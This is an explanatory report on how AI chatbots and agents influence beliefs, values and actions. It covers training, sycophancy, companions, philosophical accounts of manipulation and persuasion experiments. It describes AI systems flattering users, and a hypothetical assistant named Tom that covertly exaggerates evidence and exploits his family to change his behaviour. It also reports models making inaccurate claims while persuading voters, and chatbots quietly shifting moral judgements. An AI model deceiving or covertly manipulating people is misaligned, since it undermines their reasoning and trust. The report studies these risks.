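# How AI systems shape beliefs, behaviour and relationships as they grow more capable and autonomous

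## What are these AI systems, and in what ways can they influence people?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions, give advice, write text and hold conversations in ordinary language. Newer products built on the same technology also carry out tasks for their users. Each relies on a large language model, a deep neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Using these systems sometimes changes what people believe, value, feel or do. *Influence* is the broad word for any such change, whether or not anyone intended it. Much of it is harmless or useful, as when someone learns from a chatbot how to descale a kettle and changes a belief and a habit for the better.

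AI systems can change people's minds in ways their makers never wanted, so intent is a poor test for influence. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes the case of Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether LaMDA, a language model for conversation, used discriminatory language. During their conversations Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient, though nobody at Google had meant it to persuade anyone of that. Google put him on leave, and he went public.

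AI systems reach a very large number of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is one of several companies that offer these systems. An effect on one in a thousand of its users would touch 1.2 million people a week. However, the user count doesn't show much about how heavily each person uses the system, because someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to it every night.

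### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights together determine what the network produces for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages, two of which have the most influence on the behaviour that users encounter.

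In pre-training, the developer feeds the network text from across the internet. The network is given the start of a passage and predicts the next word. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. This repeats for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To predict better, the network has to learn grammar, facts and styles of argument, but it also picks up the misconceptions of the people who wrote the text. Burtell and Woodside report that when someone asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what cold weather tells us about global warming, it replied that global warming was a hoax.

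A model at this stage only continues text. Post-training turns it into a system that responds to users. The developer may first train it further on examples of good replies. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a reward or a penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics or computer code, a program can check whether the answer is right. Advice, tone and tact can't be checked this way, so the reward comes from human preferences. For example, a user might ask whether to lend money to a cousin, and a rater might prefer the warmer of two replies the model drafts. After many thousands of such choices, the model is warm with everyone.

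Developers shape a chatbot's opinions and manner through training rather than writing them line by line. They do write documents that describe how a model should behave, but training moves the model towards that description with varying success. Raters may also reward traits without noticing, such as a confident tone or a compliment, which is one way a system could pick up manipulative habits that no one asked for. Engineers cannot open the finished model and look up its view on lending money. They can inspect all the weights, but these are numbers, not rules, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as "poorly understood".

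When people call AI systems complex, they can mean their size (how many weights, how much training), their range of skills, or behaviour that is hard to inspect or predict. These often grow together, but they don't have to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work longer on a question before they answer, and less from size alone. "Bigger models are more persuasive" and "more capable models are more persuasive" are therefore different claims that need different evidence.

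An AI system is a product built around one or more models, which are trained networks. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, filters, web access and links to other applications. Some of the features that affect users most belong to the product. *Memory* is information about a user that a system stores in one session and uses in later ones. *Personalisation* means adapting what the system says to the information it has about that user. A company can add or remove either feature without changing the model's weights.

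### Autonomy of the system, autonomy of the person

An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools and takes several steps by itself to reach a goal. The model drafts a plan, and the software around it carries out the first step, such as a web search or a calendar entry. The result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or gets stuck. *System autonomy* is the extent to which a system plans, starts and completes actions without a person directing each step.

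OpenAI's "dots", launched in September 2026, are consumer AI agents that can work with some autonomy. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an agent with its own cloud computer and browser and connections to more than 4,000 apps. It keeps working after the user closes the chat, suggests or completes next steps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese version of the launch page, adds that a dot learns its user's preferences and ways of thinking, and promises finished work before the user thinks to ask for it. OpenAI first offered dots to users on the Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans in eligible markets. On 2 December, it extended them to the Plus plan at no extra cost and gave Plus users in the United States a feature for completing purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots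 opens up*).

Personal autonomy, as distinct from the autonomy of AI systems, is a person's ability to form beliefs and make choices by their own reasoning and values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as self-rule and divides it into three parts. A person needs values and motives that are really their own (authenticity), the freedom and opportunity to act on them (agency, in a sense unrelated to software agents), and the competence to understand a situation and plan, on which the other two depend.

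A person sometimes loses autonomy as an AI system gains it, but either can happen without the other. A chatbot that only answers questions has almost no autonomy and can still talk someone out of their own judgement, while an agent that handles a week of tedious paperwork may leave its user freer to do what they care about. Whether a system's autonomy reduces a person's depends on which decisions the person hands over, and whether they would hand them over on reflection.

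### The routes of influence

Recommendation systems were shaping what people saw and thought well before chatbots became common. They rank posts, videos or products for each user, often to maximise clicks or time on the service, and use each click to refine later rankings. Burtell and Woodside recount the criticism that YouTube's and Facebook's algorithms led users towards steadily more extreme material because it held their attention. They also describe the subtler worry that a system might score better by changing users' tastes to make them easier to predict. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, found shifts of this kind in simulated users, though in 2023 it was unclear whether real feeds had the same effect. Unlike feeds, which mostly select things that other people made, a chatbot writes its own text for one reader and can reply when the reader objects.

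Chatbots still influence people in the oldest way, by selecting the information they see. A search engine returns a list of sources to compare, whereas a chatbot typically gives one fluent answer. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, part of a think-tank study of AI and human autonomy, argues that this fluency and the lack of visible alternatives make people less likely to check the answer. Someone who asks which dishwasher to buy may read about two models and never learn that there were thirty. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that use of search in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year and that an advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. These figures show why people care who selects the information, though neither is evidence that payment changes the answers.

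A chatbot can also influence people through argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces an exchange with a person who doubted that burning jet fuel could have melted the steel in the World Trade Center. The system agreed that the fuel burns below steel's melting point, then pointed out that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius and can give way without melting. This is persuasion, which is influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. In this case the system gave reasons the person could look up, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning.

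AI systems can also influence people by agreeing with them, which is harder to notice because the person's opinion doesn't seem to change. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a user might describe a quarrel with their sister and ask who was in the wrong. If the model sides with the user, they become more certain that they were right, and perhaps don't phone her. CFG cites a comparison in which leading models affirmed users' feelings and endorsed their judgements around 45% more often than people did in similar situations. It also notes that models become more likely to agree when they have more information about the user.

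An *AI companion* is a chatbot that a company designs, or a person uses, for friendship, romance or emotional support. A typical user tells it about their day each evening. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some companion apps have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, fun and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing to use them, ahead of wanting companionship. Microsoft created Xiaoice, a companion popular in China, in 2014, before ChatGPT existed, and its designers explicitly optimised it for long conversations. An in-house study cited by Burtell and Woodside counted 23 conversational turns per session, compared with an average of nine between people texting each other. People can also become attached to a chatbot unintentionally, through conversations that started with work.

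AI systems can influence people even through help that seems harmless, such as drafting a letter to the local paper for a user to edit and sign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot that leaned towards a particular view. Both their texts and their own opinions shifted towards that view. People may attribute such a change to their own thinking because they regard the text as their own.

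Finally, an agent can influence people by acting for them. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* describes everyday tasks such as scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements. If an agent books a flight, its user may never consider taking the train. The options the agent searched have then affected what the user does, without any argument or change in belief.

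In practice, these routes of influence overlap. An AI companion that remembers last month's conversations can select what information to present, agree with the user and argue for a view in the same reply, which makes it hard to tell which of these influenced the user.

### How researchers measure influence

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen's talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists five methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Researchers can test whether a model refuses requests to influence someone, run long conversations between the model and a simulated user, have experts try to provoke bad behaviour, analyse logs of real use, or run randomised trials with human participants. The cheaper methods, which are the common ones, can show that a model produces a persuasive argument, but whether the argument persuades someone depends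 on who they are, what they already thought, and how long the exchange lasts. Gausen's team therefore treats randomised trials as the gold standard, and has run them with nearly 100,000 people.

In a typical trial, researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, have them talk with an AI system, and then ask again. Suppose 200 people rate their agreement with "My town should ban cars from its centre" on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers toss a coin to assign each person to a chatbot that argues for the ban or one that chats about cooking. The people assigned to the cooking chatbot are the control group.

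| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the ban | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Chatbot talks about cooking | 50 | 52 | +2 |

People in the cooking group also changed their answers, perhaps because answering a question once makes them think about it. The effect of the argument is the difference between the two groups' changes, 8 − 2 = 6 *percentage points*, where one point is one step on the 0 to 100 scale. (A rise from 50 to 55 is five percentage points, but ten per cent.) This figure is an average, so it could mean that everybody's answer changed a little, or that one person in ten moved by sixty points and the rest didn't change their answers.

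Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation in the car study is 24 points, the 6-point effect is 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 standard deviations. A shift of 0.4 steps on a seven-step scale with a standard deviation of 1.6 is the same size. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 60% of it.

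The measured influence of an AI system depends on what it is compared with. In one experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked with an AI system and by 9 after they talked with another person. The eight-point gap shows how much more beliefs shifted with an AI persuader than with a human one, but not how far they would have shifted without any conversation.

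Ratings can also record changes that are shallow or temporary, a weakness psychologists knew about long before chatbots. Burtell and Woodside borrow a distinction from Carl Hovland and colleagues, early researchers on persuasion, between an opinion, the answer a person usually gives to a question, and an attitude, the inclination to approach or avoid something. A conversation can change a person's opinion without changing their attitude, and someone who seems persuaded may return to their earlier view within hours. More careful trials therefore ask again weeks later, or measure something people do, such as giving money.

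## When is influence by an AI system wrong?

A randomised trial can show that a chatbot changed people's minds, but the size of the change is a poor guide to whether the influence was wrong. A system that persuades a smoker to quit may have a far larger effect than one that persuades a pensioner to choose a slightly worse savings account. Judging such cases requires knowing how the system influenced the person and whether the person ended up better or worse off, and philosophers disagree about which matters more.

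### Five forms of influence

Suppose Tom, who is 58 and dislikes exercise, has an AI assistant that can talk to him, edit his calendar and control the devices in his house. To get him to walk in the evenings, it could explain what regular walking does for blood pressure and give him the studies to read. That would be *rational persuasion*, which works through reasons and evidence he can examine. If it falsely told him that his doctor had called to insist on a walk, that would be *deception*, which means planting a false belief.

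The assistant could also refuse to switch on the television until Tom had walked. This is *coercion*, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines as constraining someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. Or the assistant could put a walk in his calendar every evening and leave him free to delete it. This would be a *nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for deliberately changing the setting in which someone decides, without removing any options. The assistant could also shame him into going out by remarking on how he looked in his holiday photographs. Most people would call that *manipulation*, though it is hard to say exactly why.

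The boundaries between forms of influence are blurred. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats deception as one kind of manipulation. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in one nudge, a nutrition label, because it helps people think. They have doubts about another, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level so that diners take it without noticing why. Real conversations also mix forms of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body.

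### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting their mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. One such shortcut is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which is why "you'll lose your progress" is more persuasive than it should be. Damage to a person's reasoning is a *process harm*, even if the person then chooses well. An *outcome harm* is a bad result of the influence, such as lost money or an injury, regardless of how the influence worked.

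Whether an AI system influences someone by fair means does not settle whether the outcome is good. An AI system might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat better, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. Good reasoning can also lead to harm when a fact is missing, as when someone accepts the case for a nutritious meal and gives it to a child without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. On the other hand, a scare story could frighten someone into seeing a doctor just in time.

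Company policies have mostly targeted harmful outcomes, for instance by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that developers should also address how models influence people, because outcomes are hard to foresee. Encouragement to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. Before releasing a model, a developer can check its messages for manipulative techniques without knowing who will read them.

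However, such a check doesn't reveal how much the messages will affect people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used the number of manipulative cues from a Google model as a proxy for process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. In nine studies with 10,101 people, the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how successfully the model changed beliefs and behaviour. A message can also be manipulative even if every sentence is accurate. El-Sayed and colleagues regard arguments in terminology the audience can't understand as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. A paragraph of statistics that rationally persuades an epidemiologist might therefore manipulate Tom.

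### What makes influence manipulative?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it. People can tell when they are being persuaded or coerced, but they often learn only afterwards that they were manipulated, and then they feel "played". This account applies well to AI systems because a user sees a message but not why the system chose that wording at that moment.

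But plenty of manipulation happens in the open, as Klenk objects in *(Online) manipulation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone. The parent knows exactly what is going on. A companion chatbot that replies "Leaving already?" whenever its user says goodnight is about as obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment, and that once people know about an influence they can take it into account. That may be true of some guilt trips, but the teenager wasn't trying to conceal anything.

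In the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation is the attempt to make someone's mental states, such as beliefs, desires and emotions, fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on something barely relevant to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense when he leads him into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and irrational jealousy.

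Nagging is also a problem for this account, because the parent who gives in may have no false belief or misplaced feeling. Noggle's newer "Mistake Account" (2025) adds another kind of error, acting against one's own better judgement, so pressure counts as manipulation when it works by getting people to do what they themselves think unwise. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher, doubts that pressure always works this way. He thinks that no definition will fit every case, and that influence can be more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation it has.

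Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong, when it is. The usual answer is that it undermines personal autonomy. Sarah Buss objects that people who give in to manipulation still make their own choice, and that much manipulation is benign, including a good deal of courtship. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so claims that a technology reduces autonomy need experimental evidence. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If either of these last two arguments is right, finding a manipulative technique in a chatbot's messages isn't enough to establish whether it wronged anyone or reduced their autonomy.

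### Can a system manipulate without human intentions?

Most definitions of manipulation were written with a human manipulator in mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine how four features of manipulation (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) might apply to a machine, and find difficulties with each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues represent this as a path from the system's action, through a change in the person, to the reward. If a video service rewards its recommendation system for viewing time, the system has an incentive to start users on long series that they then feel they must finish. An incentive alone doesn't make a system manipulative, because training may never lead it to act on the incentive. A language model can also manipulate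 without such an incentive, by imitating the manipulative characters in the novels it learned from.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, even if it has no conscious wish. One way to look for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. Suppose Tom stops reacting to remarks about his photographs, and the assistant switches to remarks about his late father, which get him walking again. That would suggest the remarks aren't accidental. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure this kind of intent, or on how much of it manipulation requires.

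*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, but they can't say exactly what a person must be unaware of. If not understanding how a chatbot works were enough, every reply would be covert to most users.

Whether an AI system's influence harms someone depends on what their current state is compared with. If any change from how the person was before counts as harm, a news service harms its readers whenever they learn something. If the comparison is with how the person would have developed without the system, someone has to decide whether the alternative is a rival service, a random feed or no service at all. Some researchers avoid choosing a baseline by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but by that standard a system that chooses maths exercises to help pupils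 learn faster is manipulative.

Intent matters most for whether a machine can manipulate at all. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so by their definition a system without intentions can't manipulate anyone, though the people who build or use it can. But even human manipulators don't always have a clear intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty, though not consciously.

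Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* proposes using function instead of intent to define manipulation. For example, the function of a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel is to lock customers in, which explains its design whatever any particular engineer intended. Requiring a function also excludes accidental influence, which some broader definitions include. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, drops intent and defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence without the user's full awareness. Read literally, this definition covers a user who unknowingly picks up a chatbot's punctuation habits.

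Klenk's own view is that manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason. A system rewarded only for results fits this description closely, because a sound argument and an effective trick earn the same reward. Machines can therefore be said to manipulate people, at least in this functional sense. People are still to blame, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are responsible for making a system safe whatever its intent.

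### Tests that start from the person

Another approach is to judge influence by its effect on the person, not by how the system works. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Under semi-ideal conditions, people have all the relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney chose modest conditions so that researchers could create or approximate them and see what people then believe or choose.

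Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use a three-part test in *Who's in Charge?*. A person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. Values here are deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort this person's picture of reality by leading them to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or the person might know the facts but be pressured, without noticing, into judging that economic needs should override the environment, which makes that judgement inauthentic. Finally, a person who understands and values the forest might be short of time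 and ask the assistant to write a public comment. If they submit a comment that misstates their position, their action doesn't fit their values, even though their mind hasn't changed.

Plenty of dependence on technology passes this test. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still see the world accurately and act on what matters to them. Deferring to someone else isn't disempowering in itself. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient is actually disempowered only if the doctor's actions depart from what the patient considers their best interest. Because a transcript seldom shows a person's real values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured this potential in users' conversations, and severe forms were rare. Occasionally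 a transcript does show those values, as when users regretted sending a message the AI had drafted and wrote "it wasn't me".

The test catches cases that accounts based on technique miss, such as the misleading comment, which an assistant could write without manipulating anybody. But it ignores how people come to their beliefs and actions. By this test, a chatbot's honest mistake disempowers its user, while a trick that leaves someone with true beliefs and fitting actions does not. Applying the test also requires someone to decide which beliefs are accurate, which is easy for questions about endangered species but much harder for disputed ones. This is partly why Tarsney avoids an objective standard.

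### One walk, several verdicts

Adding details to Tom's case shows where the accounts disagree. He has asked the assistant to help him walk every evening because he wants to stay healthy for his granddaughter. One wet evening he types that he'll skip his walk. The assistant replies that half an hour outside will transform his sleep tonight, which exaggerates the evidence, and mentions his granddaughter's football match on Saturday. The system has learned from his past behaviour that mentioning her gets him to walk, and Tom doesn't know this. The company rewarded the system for completed walks, and nobody there thought of exaggerating or of using his family. Tom goes out, and by summer his blood pressure has fallen.

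| Account | The exaggerated promise about sleep | The well-timed mention of his granddaughter |
|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Process harm, no outcome harm | Process harm only if it degrades his thinking; no outcome harm |
| Susser and colleagues | Manipulation only if someone intended it | Manipulation only if someone intended it |
| Noggle | Produces a false belief | No fault if his feeling for her suits the situation |
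| Klenk | Manipulation: the system used what worked | Manipulation: the system used what worked |
| Carroll and colleagues | Incentive and covertness; intent uncertain; no clear harm | Incentive and covertness; intent uncertain; no clear harm |
| Tarsney | Deceptive, but he would endorse the walk | Neither deceptive nor manipulative |
| Sharma and colleagues | One inaccurate belief; action fits his values | Not disempowering |

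Nearly everyone is troubled by the promise about sleep, but people disagree about the mention of Tom's granddaughter. She is why he wanted to walk, so he was responding to a good reason, but he couldn't see what the system was doing. Whether the mention was wrong depends on which of those two facts matters.

Small changes to the story produce different disagreements. Suppose Tom never asked for help and, knowing all the facts, would rather spend his evenings reading. His blood pressure still falls, so there is no evidence of harm to his health. But the assistant has led him away from the choice he would endorse, which Tarsney would call manipulation. Or suppose the assistant gives him only honest arguments, and he collapses from a heart condition nobody knew about. The outcome is terrible, but the assistant did not bypass his reasoning.

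### Covert influence that helps

Most philosophers hold that manipulation always, or nearly always, counts against an action, although other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the exaggeration was wrong in one respect even if Tom is healthier and would have wanted to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend seems to have done the right thing on balance, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. In TU Delft's interview *Manipulation and the ethics of generative AI*, Klenk says of health apps that good effects can justify manipulating someone into exercising, but that doing so is "never morally neutral".

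Cohen disagrees, arguing that manipulation isn't even typically bad, since people constantly use it to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward moments. Defenders of nudging add that some influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put something at eye level and an assistant has to word its reminder somehow. The encyclopedia counters with the analogy of a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

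The case for covert help is even weaker when an AI system provides it. Someone has to decide what is good for the user, and Tarsney points out that this would in effect mean training systems to promote the values of their developers or regulators. An assistant can also ask for consent, and Carroll and colleagues hold that people who know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it are not manipulated. Tom could agree in January that the assistant should bring up his granddaughter whenever he wavers, and the reminder would probably still work, but the promise about sleep would stop working once he knew it was exaggerated. Preventing a skipped walk doesn't justify influence that depends on secrecy, which needs a reason closer to the one the woman's friend had.

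### When influence changes the values that judge it

Both Tarsney's test and the test of Sharma and colleagues appeal to what the person values or would endorse, so they work badly if the system has changed those values. Suppose a man who cares a great deal about his friends talks to a chatbot every night for a year and comes to think friendship overrated. He now approves of the change, though it would have appalled his earlier self. But earlier selves aren't reliable judges either, because someone who outgrows a prejudice might also have appalled their earlier self.

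An experiment suggests that chatbots can change people's moral judgements without their noticing. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Each person then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and others with a neutral one. On a nine-point scale, ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the influence.

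The study is small, and its participants were young. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme answers also tend to move toward the middle when people are simply asked again. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings began near the middle of the scale, though Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule it out. A changed verdict on a manager also falls short of a changed value in Sharma and colleagues' sense.

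A conversation can have this kind of effect without a persuasive aim. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), up to ten minutes with a chatbot acting as a thinking partner shifted people's stated priorities towards personal concerns. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations larger than among people who used a non-interactive AI, and it receded quickly. This is a practical reason to wait after a conversation before asking for approval. But waiting won't always help, since the changes Teng and colleagues measured were still there after two weeks.

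Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they would like the system to affect them, and asking later whether they approve of the change. A change that people wanted beforehand and still approve of afterwards is easier to defend than one they approve of only afterwards. But requiring both would rule out changes that nobody could have wanted in advance, such as a new love of opera.

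A better reply is to ask whether the earlier self would accept the method of influence rather than its result. Someone who can't imagine giving up meat can still accept now that a good argument might persuade them to, and can refuse to let a system wear them down with a hundred slanted summaries. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues rate a conversation as having no potential for distorted value judgements when an AI system helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement.

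The method can itself be corrupted, because a system could also change what a person accepts as a good argument. Someone who has come to trust only the chatbot will approve of any way it persuades them. Their endorsement is then weak evidence, and it helps if people who knew them before, and who haven't been talking to the same system, can tell them what has changed.

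## How far can a conversation with an AI change beliefs, values and actions?

Talking to a chatbot can weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, even though many psychologists thought that people hold such beliefs to meet emotional needs and therefore resist evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had used evidence that was too weak and too general. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some participants then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which gave them evidence about that particular theory. The control group had a conversation about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to 64, and the effect was still there two months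 later. People also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered.

As Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about this study, a formal warning that stops short of retraction. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that some published values were hard to reproduce from the public data, and that the screening rules in the article didn't match those in the analysis. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. Their main analyses now include 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20%. Only the first of their two experiments, which had 748 participants after screening, included the two-month follow-up.

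The experiment didn't test whether a person could have done as well as the chatbot. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled twelve estimates from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI directly with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. However, results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues think the model, the subject and the format together account for most of this variation, though twelve estimates are too few to separate their effects. Five of the estimates came from models of the GPT-3 generation, and seven came from single written messages with no conversation. AI and human persuaders were roughly equal in the experiments available in May 2025, but that is weak evidence of how a current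 model performs in a long exchange.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic AI-written message with AI conversations that encouraged people to think an issue through. The conversations were not clearly more persuasive than the message.

### Voters in three countries

Conversations with AI models changed voters' preferences in experiments on three national elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The effects on candidate preference were larger than researchers usually find for traditional video adverts. The conversations lasted only three to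 five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Lin and colleagues also found an effect in a fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

Arguments about policy that used facts and evidence were more persuasive than arguments about a candidate's character, but the facts weren't always right. According to Nature Asia (2025), models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the other side in all three countries, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

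As Nature Asia notes, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain. The warning may have made some participants more resistant, but they had also agreed to a political argument, which many voters would avoid. Adverts are also a fairly weak comparison, since a single advert usually changes very few minds.

### Against champion debaters

A stronger test sets AI against people who are very good at persuasion and have a reason to try hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran this test in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting any data.

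In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Software randomly matched them with an AI or a human, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and were instructed to persuade by providing information.

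The first human opponents were ordinary online workers. To find better ones, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth. They then recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the ten policy positions, and paid them to research the issues. Finally, they recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically tried to persuade strangers in about 10,000 conversations. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000.

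| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

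Selection and training helped, since the debaters moved people nearly twice as far as the ordinary workers did, but even the debaters had only about two-thirds of the AI's effect. In the first two experiments, the most persuasive individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader, depending on the group.

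The AI led on all ten issues. Its advantage was a little smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

The contest suited the AI in some ways. Everything happened in writing, and a debater or canvasser may do better face to face. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human side, which also stopped people from using prepared paragraphs. People also couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. And the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. The experiments didn't include friends or family doctors, who might be more convincing than a debating champion.

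### Why the AI was more persuasive

To test whether debaters could become more persuasive by studying the AI that had beaten them, Hackenburg and colleagues invited them back, and 43 came. A coaching tool let them talk to the AI, read the instructions it had worked from, and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind. At any point in a transcript, they could ask what the AI would have written in their place. They spent two four-hour sessions with the tool before trying again to persuade people on the same issues.

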